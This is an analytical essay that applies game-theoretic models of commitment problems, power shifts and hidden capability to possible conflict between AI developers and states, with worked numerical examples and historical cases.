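# Commitment Problems and Preventive Conflict among AI Developers and States

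## What AI rivals bargain over, and why fighting is a puzzle

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have the power and a reason to break it. Political scientists use the idea to explain wars between states, especially preventive attacks, which a state launches to stop a rival from growing stronger. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where the rivals may be two states, two developers (the companies and laboratories that build advanced AI models), or a developer and its own government.

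The stakes are high because AI may come to match people across most cognitive tasks (AGI) or far exceed them (superintelligence). The first developer or state to have superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Those rivals would then have a motive to interfere before that happened. That motive alone does not explain why they would fight, because they could avoid the damage of a conflict by negotiating to share chips, sell access to models or agree on limits.

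In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objected that most of the standard accounts of war show only why an attack looked worthwhile to the attacker, and don't explain why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred. Both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins, so they would do better to reach the same final settlement without it.

### The bargaining range

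Suppose A and B dispute a prize of size 1, say all the computing capacity the two will have over the next decade. If they fight, A takes everything with probability 0.7, B takes everything with probability 0.3, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. Both sides prefer a deal to fighting if A's share is between 0.6 and 0.8, because A then gets more than 0.6 and B gets more than 0.2. These shares are the bargaining range. If A gets 0.7, each side is 0.1 better off than it could expect to be after a fight.

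In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, and the balance of strength only moves it up or down. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.85, the range becomes 0.75 to 0.95, and B does worse but still prefers a deal to fighting. This is why the economists Baliga and Sjostrom hold that the balance of power and the distribution of resources cannot explain a war by themselves.

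Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake, which matters a good deal for AI. If the damage from fighting stays the same but the prize becomes ten times as valuable, each side's cost drops to 0.01 and the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.71. A deal still exists, but a slight disagreement about A's chances would be enough to keep the two sides from finding it. If fighting would wreck the chip factories and data centres that both sides want, the costs rise again and the range widens.

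The result also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. Fearon assumes that they like half the prize at least as much as a fifty-fifty chance of all of it, and he doubts that many leaders have felt otherwise. This assumption may hold less well for AI. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. That might be roughly right if the party with more compute could outgrow the other and then dominate it. A now needs a share of about 0.77 to match its 0.6 from fighting, and B needs about 0.45 to match its 0.2. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. The parties could still draw lots at odds of 0.7 to 0.3, which would give each the same chances as a fight without the damage. But the loser would have to accept the result while still able to fight.

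Fearon offers three explanations of why rational rivals fight even though a bargaining range exists. The first is each side's private information about its own capability or resolve, which it can gain by misrepresenting. The second is the commitment problem, in which the parties can see a good deal but one of them would have an incentive to break it. The third is an indivisible prize, which allows only a few settlements, none of them inside the range.

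He gives indivisible prizes the least weight. Rivals can usually add money, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots, and when they don't, the obstacle tends to be domestic politics. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian war, the two candidates could in principle have alternated as king, but no public would have accepted it. The AI case seems to fit his view. A decisive strategic advantage looks indivisible because only one party can have it, but the holder could share the income and security it brings. The commitment problem is ensuring that the holder would keep sharing them.

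Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads. On this view, the bargaining model can identify rivalries in which a deal is fragile, but it cannot predict which of them will end in an attack.

### What rivals could share or seize

The five most important kinds of asset are chips and data centres, electricity, training data, skilled staff and model weights. The first two make up compute, the physical means of training and running models. The weights are the finished product, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. These assets differ in ways that affect what a deal could contain and what an attacker could gain.

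| Asset | Division | Copying | Movement | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | By number, or by hours of use | Only by manufacture in a few specialised plants | Easy in small lots | Possible once an attacker finds them |
| Data centres | By renting out capacity | Only by building another, with its power supply | Impossible | Possible; they are large, fixed targets |
| Training data | Easy | Cheap | Easy | Hard once several copies exist |
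| Model weights | Access divides, the weights do not | Cheap | Easy over a network | Hard once several copies exist |
| Skilled staff | By joint projects | Only by years of training | Up to the person, within visa and contract rules | Possible, by detention or killing |

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Their share was 63% in early 2024. Cloud companies often rent their capacity to developers, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A government that wanted to limit or take over a developer's training would therefore have to deal with the cloud company as well.

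The supply of new chips depends on very few places. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei. Data and staff are much more scattered. Much training data is public, and developers and governments keep the rest. Staff can resign and take what they know to a competitor.

Developers hold the weights of their own models and decide whether to publish them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Weights are awkward to bargain with because a recipient can return the file and keep a copy, whereas a party that rents out chips in its own data centre can switch them off if the tenant breaks the agreement. Access to compute or to a hosted model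 therefore suits rivals better than weights when they want an exchange that either side can stop.

### Forms of conflict

Conflict over these assets need not involve shooting, and the milder forms are already common. The mildest is denial of supply, in which one party cuts another off from chips, equipment or materials. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but many reach China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that these restricted Nvidia chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs data also point to smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China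 recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

China can also withhold supplies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

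Theft covers weights, data and trade secrets. Unlike seizing territory, it closes the gap with the leader while leaving the leader with the original. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives part of the same benefit and needs only ordinary access to the stronger model. Only governments can use legal takeover, and only against developers and data centres within their reach. A state may order a company to hand over a model, follow government direction or accept public ownership.

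Sabotage is meant to slow a rival, for example by corrupting a training run or cutting a data centre's power, and the saboteur may hope to stay hidden. A military strike on data centres or chip plants does the same openly and at far greater risk.

The bargaining model makes some of these forms of conflict more puzzling than others. Its width rule implies that a deal saves little when fighting uses up and destroys little. Stealing a copy of a model takes few resources and destroys nothing, so theft between parties who could have negotiated a licence is not very surprising. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centre is much harder to explain, because both sides could suffer enormous losses and the range of better deals is correspondingly wide.

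### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state attacks preventively when it fears a rival's future strength, and pre-emptively when it believes the rival is about to attack. Bombing a data centre is preventive if the state fears that the model in training there would leave it helpless in two years, but pre-emptive if it expects the system inside to disable its air defences tonight. Discussions of AI often use "pre-emptive" for both, which obscures a practical difference. Someone worried about a pre-emptive attack looks for signs of attack preparations and tries to calm the crisis. Someone worried about a preventive attack has to watch chip purchases, construction and research progress, and the danger may grow while relations are calm.

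Fearon argues that an expected power shift, a change over time in what each side could win by fighting, is not enough to make preventive war rational. The rising side does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has reason to offer concessions now and more later. The offer fails only if the rising side cannot commit to making the later concessions once it is strong.

Advanced AI may blur the line between preventive and preemptive attacks. A state that expected a rival to complete a superintelligent system within weeks, and to use it immediately to disarm everyone else, would face both a future shift in power and an imminent attack. It would therefore be useful to know how long a rival would wait to use the capability after gaining it, but outsiders would find this hard to judge.

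### How far apart the leaders are now

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI mostly compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. This comparison is a rough guide to the national gap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next release. The top public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model,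 Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In cybersecurity, the skill closest to sabotage and theft, the gap is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that China's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 171 for the two leaders, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which warns that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI, using its own tests on slightly older open models, measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Together, these estimates suggest a Chinese lag of three to seven months, with no clear trend.

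These figures compare public models, but the leading laboratories hold stronger ones that they have not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders of critical software, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Chinese developers may also hold back models, so the private gap could be wider or narrower than the public one, and each side has to guess its size.

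The difference in compute is far larger than a lag of a few months suggests. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. 何 reports from the same data that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close, partly by using methods that need less compute, such as distillation. But if capability starts to follow compute more closely, the American lead will grow, and a government in Beijing that expects this has more reason to fear waiting than today's model scores suggest.

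## Theory: why promises about future power fail

A declining state can predict whether its rival will still want to keep a promise once the rival is stronger. Political scientists usually study this problem by assuming that both sides know everything relevant about each other, which rules out bluff and misjudgement as reasons to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, defends the assumption by pointing out that some wars begin after uncertainty has fallen. Britain was unsure for much of the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after becoming confident that nothing it was willing to concede would be enough.

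### A two-year example

Suppose two rivals, one of them declining, divide the world's frontier compute each year. This year's compute is worth 1 and next year's is worth 0.9, because both sides discount the future, so the two years together are worth 1.9. A war this year would settle the division for both years, and the declining side would win it with probability 0.7. If it waits until next year, its probability of winning falls to 0.2. War in either year lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

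Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23 to the declining side. To avoid a war while it is weak, the rising side can offer at most all of this year's compute, worth 1. Next year the declining side could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so the rising side will offer 0.1 and keep the rest. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 to the declining side, which is less than 1.23, so it attacks.

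War now gives the rising side 0.3 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.47, so both sides would prefer an enforceable deal that gave the declining side between 1.23 and 1.43 of the total. For example, the declining side could take all of this year's compute and a third of next year's, which would give it 1.30 and leave 0.60 for its rival. The rising side would sign this deal today, but next year it would have no reason to hand over a third of the compute when the declining side would accept a tenth.

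The two sides lack someone to enforce the deal. Two developers in the same country could write next year's share into a contract, and a court could enforce it against the stronger one for as long as that developer still had to obey courts. Two states have no such court. A developer bargaining with its own government falls between these cases, because the government may be able to change the law that protects the bargain.

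As Fearon puts it, the declining side in this example fears the peace it will have to accept, not a future attack. He reads the 1991 war over Kuwait the same way. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded.

He also notes that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. Next year the rising side could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it would give up as much as 0.3 to avoid war. If the declining side could bind itself now to fight next year if offered less than 0.3, the rising side would offer 0.3. Peace would then be worth 1.27 to the declining side, which would have no need to attack. But the threat isn't believable, because next year the declining side would do no better by fighting than by accepting 0.1.

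Fearon finds the same logic in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing strength partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and so threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of a stronger Russia mainly made them more willing to risk war.

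### How large the shift has to be

Let *q* be the declining side's chance of winning next year. Peace is good enough if 1 + 0.9 × (*q* − 0.1) is at least 1.23, which requires *q* to stay above about 0.36. So the declining side can lose almost half of its original chance before it prefers to attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves the general result for two periods. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising side's chances now and later, δ is the discount factor and *c* is the declining side's cost of war, no peaceful outcome exists when

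*p*<sub>2</sub> > [(1 + δ)/δ] *p*<sub>1</sub> + [(1 − δ)/δ] *c*.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.64, which is the same threshold seen from the rising side.

This threshold assumes that the rising side dictates next year's terms. Powell derives a condition under which no believable promise could keep the peace, however generous the rising side wanted to be. Call the rising side 1 and the declining side 2. Let *M*(*t*) be what a side can secure by fighting at time *t*, and let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide from then on. Bargaining must fail if

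δ*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)].

The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising party could take by force, with next year's value discounted. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two parties save by not fighting. In other words, peace is impossible when power shifts by more than the surplus within one round of bargaining.

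The two-year example does not meet this condition because the rising side's value for fighting grows by 0.16, from 0.47 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is less than the surplus of 1.9 − 0.47 − 1.23 = 0.20. The declining side attacks anyway because it expects its rival to take all of next year's gains from peace. Powell's condition would hold only if *q* were below about 0.16. Between 0.16 and 0.36, war or peace depends on how the two sides expect to split those gains, so a custom or institution that reliably gave the weaker party a decent share could prevent the attack.

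The thresholds also depend heavily on how long the stakes last. Fearon's own model has no final year, and the winner of the war keeps the whole prize forever. Powell uses a similar model in which war permanently destroys part of the prize. The table applies both models to a declining side that has a 0.7 chance of winning a war fought now.

| What the sides divide, and what war costs | Attack if *q* falls below, when the rising side sets later terms | Attack if *q* falls below, when the declining side gets the best believable terms |
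|---|---|---|
| Two years' compute; a single cost of 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Compute every year for ever; a single cost of 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Compute every year for ever; war destroys 10% of it each year | 0.65 | 0.54 |

When the stakes last indefinitely, a generous deal in one year makes up for very little of what a state loses in later years. In the middle row, a fall from 0.70 to 0.64 is enough to cause war, whichever side sets the terms. This applies to AI because a decisive strategic advantage is by definition a lasting lead. A state that expects its rival to gain one faces the situation in the lower rows. If it expects to catch up within a few months, it has much less reason to attack.

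Powell shows that pre-emptive attacks fit the same condition. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which itself shifts power to the rival. In Fearon's version, no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. If each side's costs are 0.1, an advantage of more than 0.2 makes every division unstable. A cyberattack that works only until the victim repairs the flaw it exploits might give such an advantage. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war by themselves, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks they more plausibly narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

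### The cost of war and the fear of subjugation

In the two-year example, increasing the damage from war barely discourages the attack at first. If the damage doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the declining side's gain from attacking falls only from 0.14 to 0.13. Greater damage makes war less attractive this year, but it also weakens the declining side's threat to fight next year, which reduces what it can expect to get from peace.

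The second effect stops when the cost reaches 0.2, because the declining side would then get nothing from fighting next year, and it can always concede and get 0. Peace is still worth 1 at any higher cost, while war is worth 1.33 minus the cost, so the motive to attack disappears above 0.33. Only the declining side's own costs count here. Damage to its rival widens the range of enforceable deals but doesn't make the rival's promise more believable.

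The calculation changes if conceding could bring a payoff below 0. Suppose a dominant rival could inflict a further loss *L* next year, such as foreign rule or the overthrow of the government, on a side that had conceded or lost the war. Conceding is then worth 1 − 0.9*L*. War now is worth 1.33 minus its cost, minus 0.3 × 0.9*L*, because the declining side loses with probability 0.3. The cost needed to prevent an attack rises to 0.33 + 0.63*L*.

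Nuclear weapons therefore make a preventive attack less likely, while the fear of subjugation makes one more likely. If nuclear retaliation raised the cost of war to 2, more than the entire prize for both years, the declining side would attack only if *L* were above about 2.7. *L* has to exceed the cost of war because an attack removes only part of the danger, and the loss is a year away. A secure nuclear arsenal may also keep *L* small, since a state that can retaliate is hard to subjugate, though experts disagree about whether advanced AI could defeat such an arsenal. In this model, the most dangerous case is one where the cost of attacking is low and the loss from the rival's later dominance would be very large. Covert sabotage may seem to fit that case if a government is confident it can hide its role.

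The cost of staying armed can push a state towards war even when power isn't shifting. Most bargaining models count the cost of fighting but treat deterrence as free, and Powell adds the cost of deterrence. When both sides are very patient, at least one prefers to attack if war would destroy a smaller share of their joint resources than the two together must spend on arms in every period. If each had to spend 6% of those resources on defence for ever, and war would destroy 10%, their combined spending of 12% would exceed the loss from war and peace would fail. President Eisenhower raised a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Rivals who had to keep a large share of their compute on defence could also come to prefer war to continued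 deterrence.

### Why handing over chips differs from handing over money

In the two-year example, the rising side would get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from peace and only 0.47 from war, so it would pay up to 0.34 this year to avoid the attack. The declining side needs only another 0.14 to choose peace. A payment in money, on top of this year's compute, would prevent the attack if the recipient could be sure of keeping it. The example ends in war partly because the rising side has only this year's compute to offer.

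Compensation in chips is more complicated because chips change who would win a later fight. Giving them to the declining side may raise its chance of winning next year above 0.2, so they can be worth more to that side than their immediate use. Giving them to the rising side makes the later problem worse.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) analyses concessions of this second kind. In its model, one state demands a share in each round, and the other accepts or goes to war. Each state's share from the previous round determines its chance of winning.

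Suppose two sides start with half each, the discount factor is again 0.9, and war would cost the conceding side a full year's prize. If they are dividing money that neither can turn into power, the side making demands can raise its share to 60%, where it stays. If they are dividing chips, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the chips, the first demand is for only one percentage point. The conceding side would resist anything larger because each chip it gives up weakens it in every later round. But the demands continue every year, so the division goes to 51:49, then 52:48, reaches 60:40 after ten years, and leaves the conceding side with nothing after fifty. The conceding side never fights, because each demand is too small to be worth a war.

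Whether the concessions stop depends on how strongly chips affect power. If each extra percentage point of chips adds only half a point to the chance of winning, the concessions shrink and the division settles at 70:30. If it adds more than one point, a clear initial lead grows until the weaker side has little or nothing left. Estimates of how compute affects national power would therefore help a government judge whether a first concession is likely to be the last.

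Money can buy chips, so the contrast between the two is sharpest where a buyer cannot get more chips at any price, which is roughly the situation export controls create. A licence to import chips is worth more than its market value to a government under such controls, and the government that grants the licence has a corresponding reason to withhold it.

### Gradual shifts and jumps

The peaceful result in Fearon's 1996 model requires that small concessions have small effects on power. Some concessions instead make a state suddenly much stronger, such as control of a mountain pass or the far bank of a river. A state might be willing to give up a little land but not the advantage that comes with it, and its rival cannot commit to leaving that advantage unused. War can then follow if the rival already prefers fighting to the existing division. In an example from Fearon's earlier article, Finland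 refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because the Finns did not trust him to stop there.

How large a jump in power must be to cause war depends on who has the bargaining power. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can lead to war if both sides are patient enough. Powell finds that this still holds when war does permanent damage, provided the dissatisfied side also sets the terms. If the other side sets them, it keeps the gains from peace, which cushion the loss of power. The jump must then be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. This is 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the prize and 0.43 if it destroys three tenths.

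Automating AI research might produce a jump of this kind. While human researchers remain essential, extra chips let a developer run more experiments and improve its position gradually. But suppose that above a certain amount of compute, AI systems could do all the research, and each improved model made the next one come faster. The chips that took a developer past that point would be worth far more than the ones before, and a rival that understood this would refuse to sell them. It might also attack a developer that was about to reach that point without its help.

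Such a point may well not exist. AI systems could take over one research task after another while people or slow experiments held back the rest. Extra compute would then add to power more smoothly, and Fearon's model would predict a long series of small concessions. The theory doesn't establish which picture is right, but it does suggest that a government that wrongly expects a jump has the same motive to attack as one that correctly expects it.

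The speed of a power shift also matters relative to the pace of negotiation, because Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in one round of bargaining. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.2 over ten rounds, each step may be small enough for a new concession to offset it. But if the negotiators meet twice a year and the whole shift takes two months, they can't adjust the terms step by step. More frequent talks could therefore help when power shifts over several months, but would do little about a shift completed within days.

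Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A few peaceful years of AI competition would therefore be weak evidence that the declining side had accepted its position.

### Bargaining over the growth of power

In the two-year example, neither state can change the fall from 0.7 to 0.2. Chadefaux objects that this assumption is often wrong, because states can bargain over their future power as well as over the prize. A rising state that will face attack if it grows too fast has a strong reason to grow more slowly.

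Suppose that the rising side gives up enough of its planned growth to keep the declining side's chance at 0.36 next year, and hands over all of this year's compute as before. The declining side now does at least as well from peace as from war, and the rising side gets about 0.67, compared with 0.47 from war. Chadefaux proves that bargaining of this kind always prevents war when states can trade the sources of their power freely, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. Fearon had suggested this possibility earlier, without a formal proof.

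States have bargained over power in many ways. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held the French navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke a preventive war. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential war materials, under a common authority that could monitor and fine members. It let Germany's economy grow while making a secret military build-up harder, and some proposals to pool compute resemble it in this respect.

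These cases show that rivals do negotiate over power, but it is harder to tell how many wars those negotiations prevented. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without the naval treaty. Chadefaux argues that the practice is more common than the record shows, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may decide against a build-up without signing any agreement that historians could find. This is plausible, but the lack of a record makes it hard to test. He acknowledges that the arms control of the 1930s failed to stop Germany's rise.

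Chadefaux's proof requires that a state can transfer or limit its capabilities in small enough amounts. Knowledge and experience are hard to give away, but Chadefaux replies that they usually matter in combination with material resources, so a state can offset them by giving up more of those resources. For AI, this means that a developer with better algorithms could accept a lower limit on its chips. The reply is weaker if algorithms improve so quickly that any chip limit soon becomes too high. It also fails when a capability arrives in one large step. Chadefaux gives the example of a state's first nuclear weapon, where the rising state may have to choose between a concession too small to prevent war and one so large that it becomes the state in danger.

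The proof also assumes that the sources of power are separate from the prize, as with cannons that help to win territory but have no other use. Compute is both a source of power and part of the prize, so a state that slows its chip purchases to reassure a rival also gives up medical research, business software and economic growth. Chadefaux shows that war becomes possible again in this case if the two sides value the future differently. The danger arises when the declining side is patient and the rising side is too impatient to make large sacrifices now for peace later. A start-up that needed to impress investors within months might be the impatient rising side if it faced a government that planned in decades.

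A state that weakens itself to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against its other rivals, and in Chadefaux's three-player model this can make war with the first neighbour the better choice. The leading AI developers all compete with one another, so a company that slowed down to reassure a foreign government could lose its place to a competitor at home. An agreement among all the leading developers would avoid this, but more parties would have to accept it.

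Domestic politics can also wreck a bargain that would benefit the country as a whole. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement in 1930 that many on the right and in the army regarded as treason, someone tried to assassinate him. Even a popular agreement may not survive a change of leader. Powell describes a related commitment problem between factions inside a state. If victory in war would help the governing faction stay in office, it may prefer war to a settlement that would leave the country richer, because its opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it after they take power.

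A declining state can also choose limited containment, which falls between trusting its rival and attacking it. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. Containment reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In the model, this evidence is strong enough to keep the declining state from escalating to preventive war, even when the power shift is large. Restrictions on chip sales might serve this purpose if the state imposing them were prepared to relax them when its rival cooperated.

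Finally, rivals can bargain over the growth of power only if each can see what the other is building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid power shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rival can observe the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If the state might be able to hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the new balance of power as an accomplished fact. The rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

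## Theory: what hidden capability does to bargaining

In the two-year example, both sides know the odds of winning in each year. Rivals in AI mostly have to guess them, and that uncertainty can lead to war even when power isn't shifting.

### A safe offer and a risky one

Suppose A and B have to divide compute worth 1. A makes an offer, and B either accepts it or fights. B would win a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, but A cannot tell which it is. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, so a strong B will accept any offer of at least 0.5 and a weak B any offer of at least 0.1.

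A can ensure peace by offering 0.5, which leaves it with 0.5. If A offers 0.1 instead, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If *r* is the chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.9 − 0.6*r* to A, which is more than 0.5 whenever *r* is below two thirds. At *r* = 0.3 the low offer is worth 0.72, so A makes it, and war follows 30% of the time.

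A accepts some risk of war in return for better terms if B turns out to be weak, so a war would not mean that A had miscalculated. If A knew B's strength, it would offer 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one, and would get 0.78 on average without any wars.

Fearon shows that under very broad conditions A's best demand carries some risk of war, provided A's costs of fighting are not too large. In this example, A gambles if *r* is below *g*/(*g* + *c*), where *g* is the gap between the strong and the weak B's chances of winning and *c* is the two sides' combined cost of war. This formula holds as long as even a weak B could expect something from fighting. If B's chance of winning were either 0.3 or 0.2, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one third, because A would gain less by guessing right. Higher costs of war also discourage the gamble. If war cost each side 0.4, A would gamble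 only when *r* was below one fifth, and if it cost each side 0.6, A would never gamble. A low offer is therefore a poor bet against a nuclear-armed rival that would respond with open war, but a much better one if the likely response is theft or minor sabotage.

A may also be unsure how costly B would find a war. Suppose both sides agree that B would win with probability 0.4, but B's cost of war could be either 0.05 or 0.35. The smallest share B would accept is then 0.35 if its cost is low and 0.05 if its cost is high. A again does better by offering 0.05, and risking war, whenever the probability that B's cost is low is below two thirds. This is why Fearon rejects the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that states that agree about their relative power are very unlikely to fight.

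### Why talk does not settle the matter

A has no reason to believe B's claim to be strong, because if the claim led A to raise its offer from 0.1 to 0.5, a weak B would gain 0.4 by making it too. Fearon proves that when announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B says, unless A chooses its demands at random, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcements. In 1914, German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but they might not have been able to believe the answers.

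*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts a case in which exaggeration backfired. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles as fast as it could instead of backing down. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

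A state may also want to look weaker than it is. Fearon notes that revealing a capability can expose it to attack or spoil the chance of a successful first strike, and that a state may hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. A commitment problem adds another reason, since a rising state will want its growth to look slow if a declining rival would attack on learning the true rate. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the secrecy helped it avoid both a race with its rivals and a harsher response from the superpowers.

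AI developers have opposing incentives that make their claims about capability hard to interpret. A laboratory that wants investment might exaggerate what its next model can do, while one that fears a government takeover might play it down. A foreign government would have to work out which motive was stronger before it could learn anything from a laboratory's claim.

Proof of a capability would be more convincing than talk, but it can destroy the advantage it reveals. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study military capabilities that depend on secrecy. An adversary has no reason to make concessions over a capability it doesn't know about, but once it learns of the capability, it may find a way to blunt it. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated, and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

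This problem is acute for many AI capabilities. If a government breaks into a rival's network to prove that it can, the rival learns which flaw to repair. A developer that lets a rival test its best model gives the rival outputs to use for distillation, and one that hands over the weights for inspection gives away the model. Even if a demonstration reveals no method, competitors learn that the goal is within reach, which may be enough to make them try harder.

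A strong rival may also gain little by proving its strength. In the example above, a strong B gets 0.5 whether or not A believes it is strong, because A never offers more than B could get by fighting. A bears the whole expected loss from not knowing B's strength. B would have a better reason to prove its strength if it could expect a share of what the two sides save by avoiding war.

### What outsiders can see of AI

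The physical side of AI is fairly visible. Satellites can photograph data centres, whose power lines and cooling equipment give a rough idea of how many chips they hold. Chip purchases leave traces in company accounts and customs data, although the very wide range in Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China suggests that this evidence can be imprecise.

It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. A data center used to train a frontier model looks much the same from above as one used to serve customers. Outsiders see little trace of a developer's algorithms, and the developer can use a model internally for months without announcing it. Spies and departing staff may know more, but a government that quotes them in a negotiation risks exposing them. An estimate of a rival's compute therefore bounds its capability only loosely if the rival might have found a much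 more efficient way to train.

Developers may not know how useful their systems would be in a conflict. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists reasons why AI capability is hard to measure. It concerns war between AI systems and humanity, but several of the reasons also apply to states. The percentage of test questions a model answers correctly does not obviously translate into a probability of winning a war. Models can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their tests, and there have been no earlier wars between such systems to learn from.

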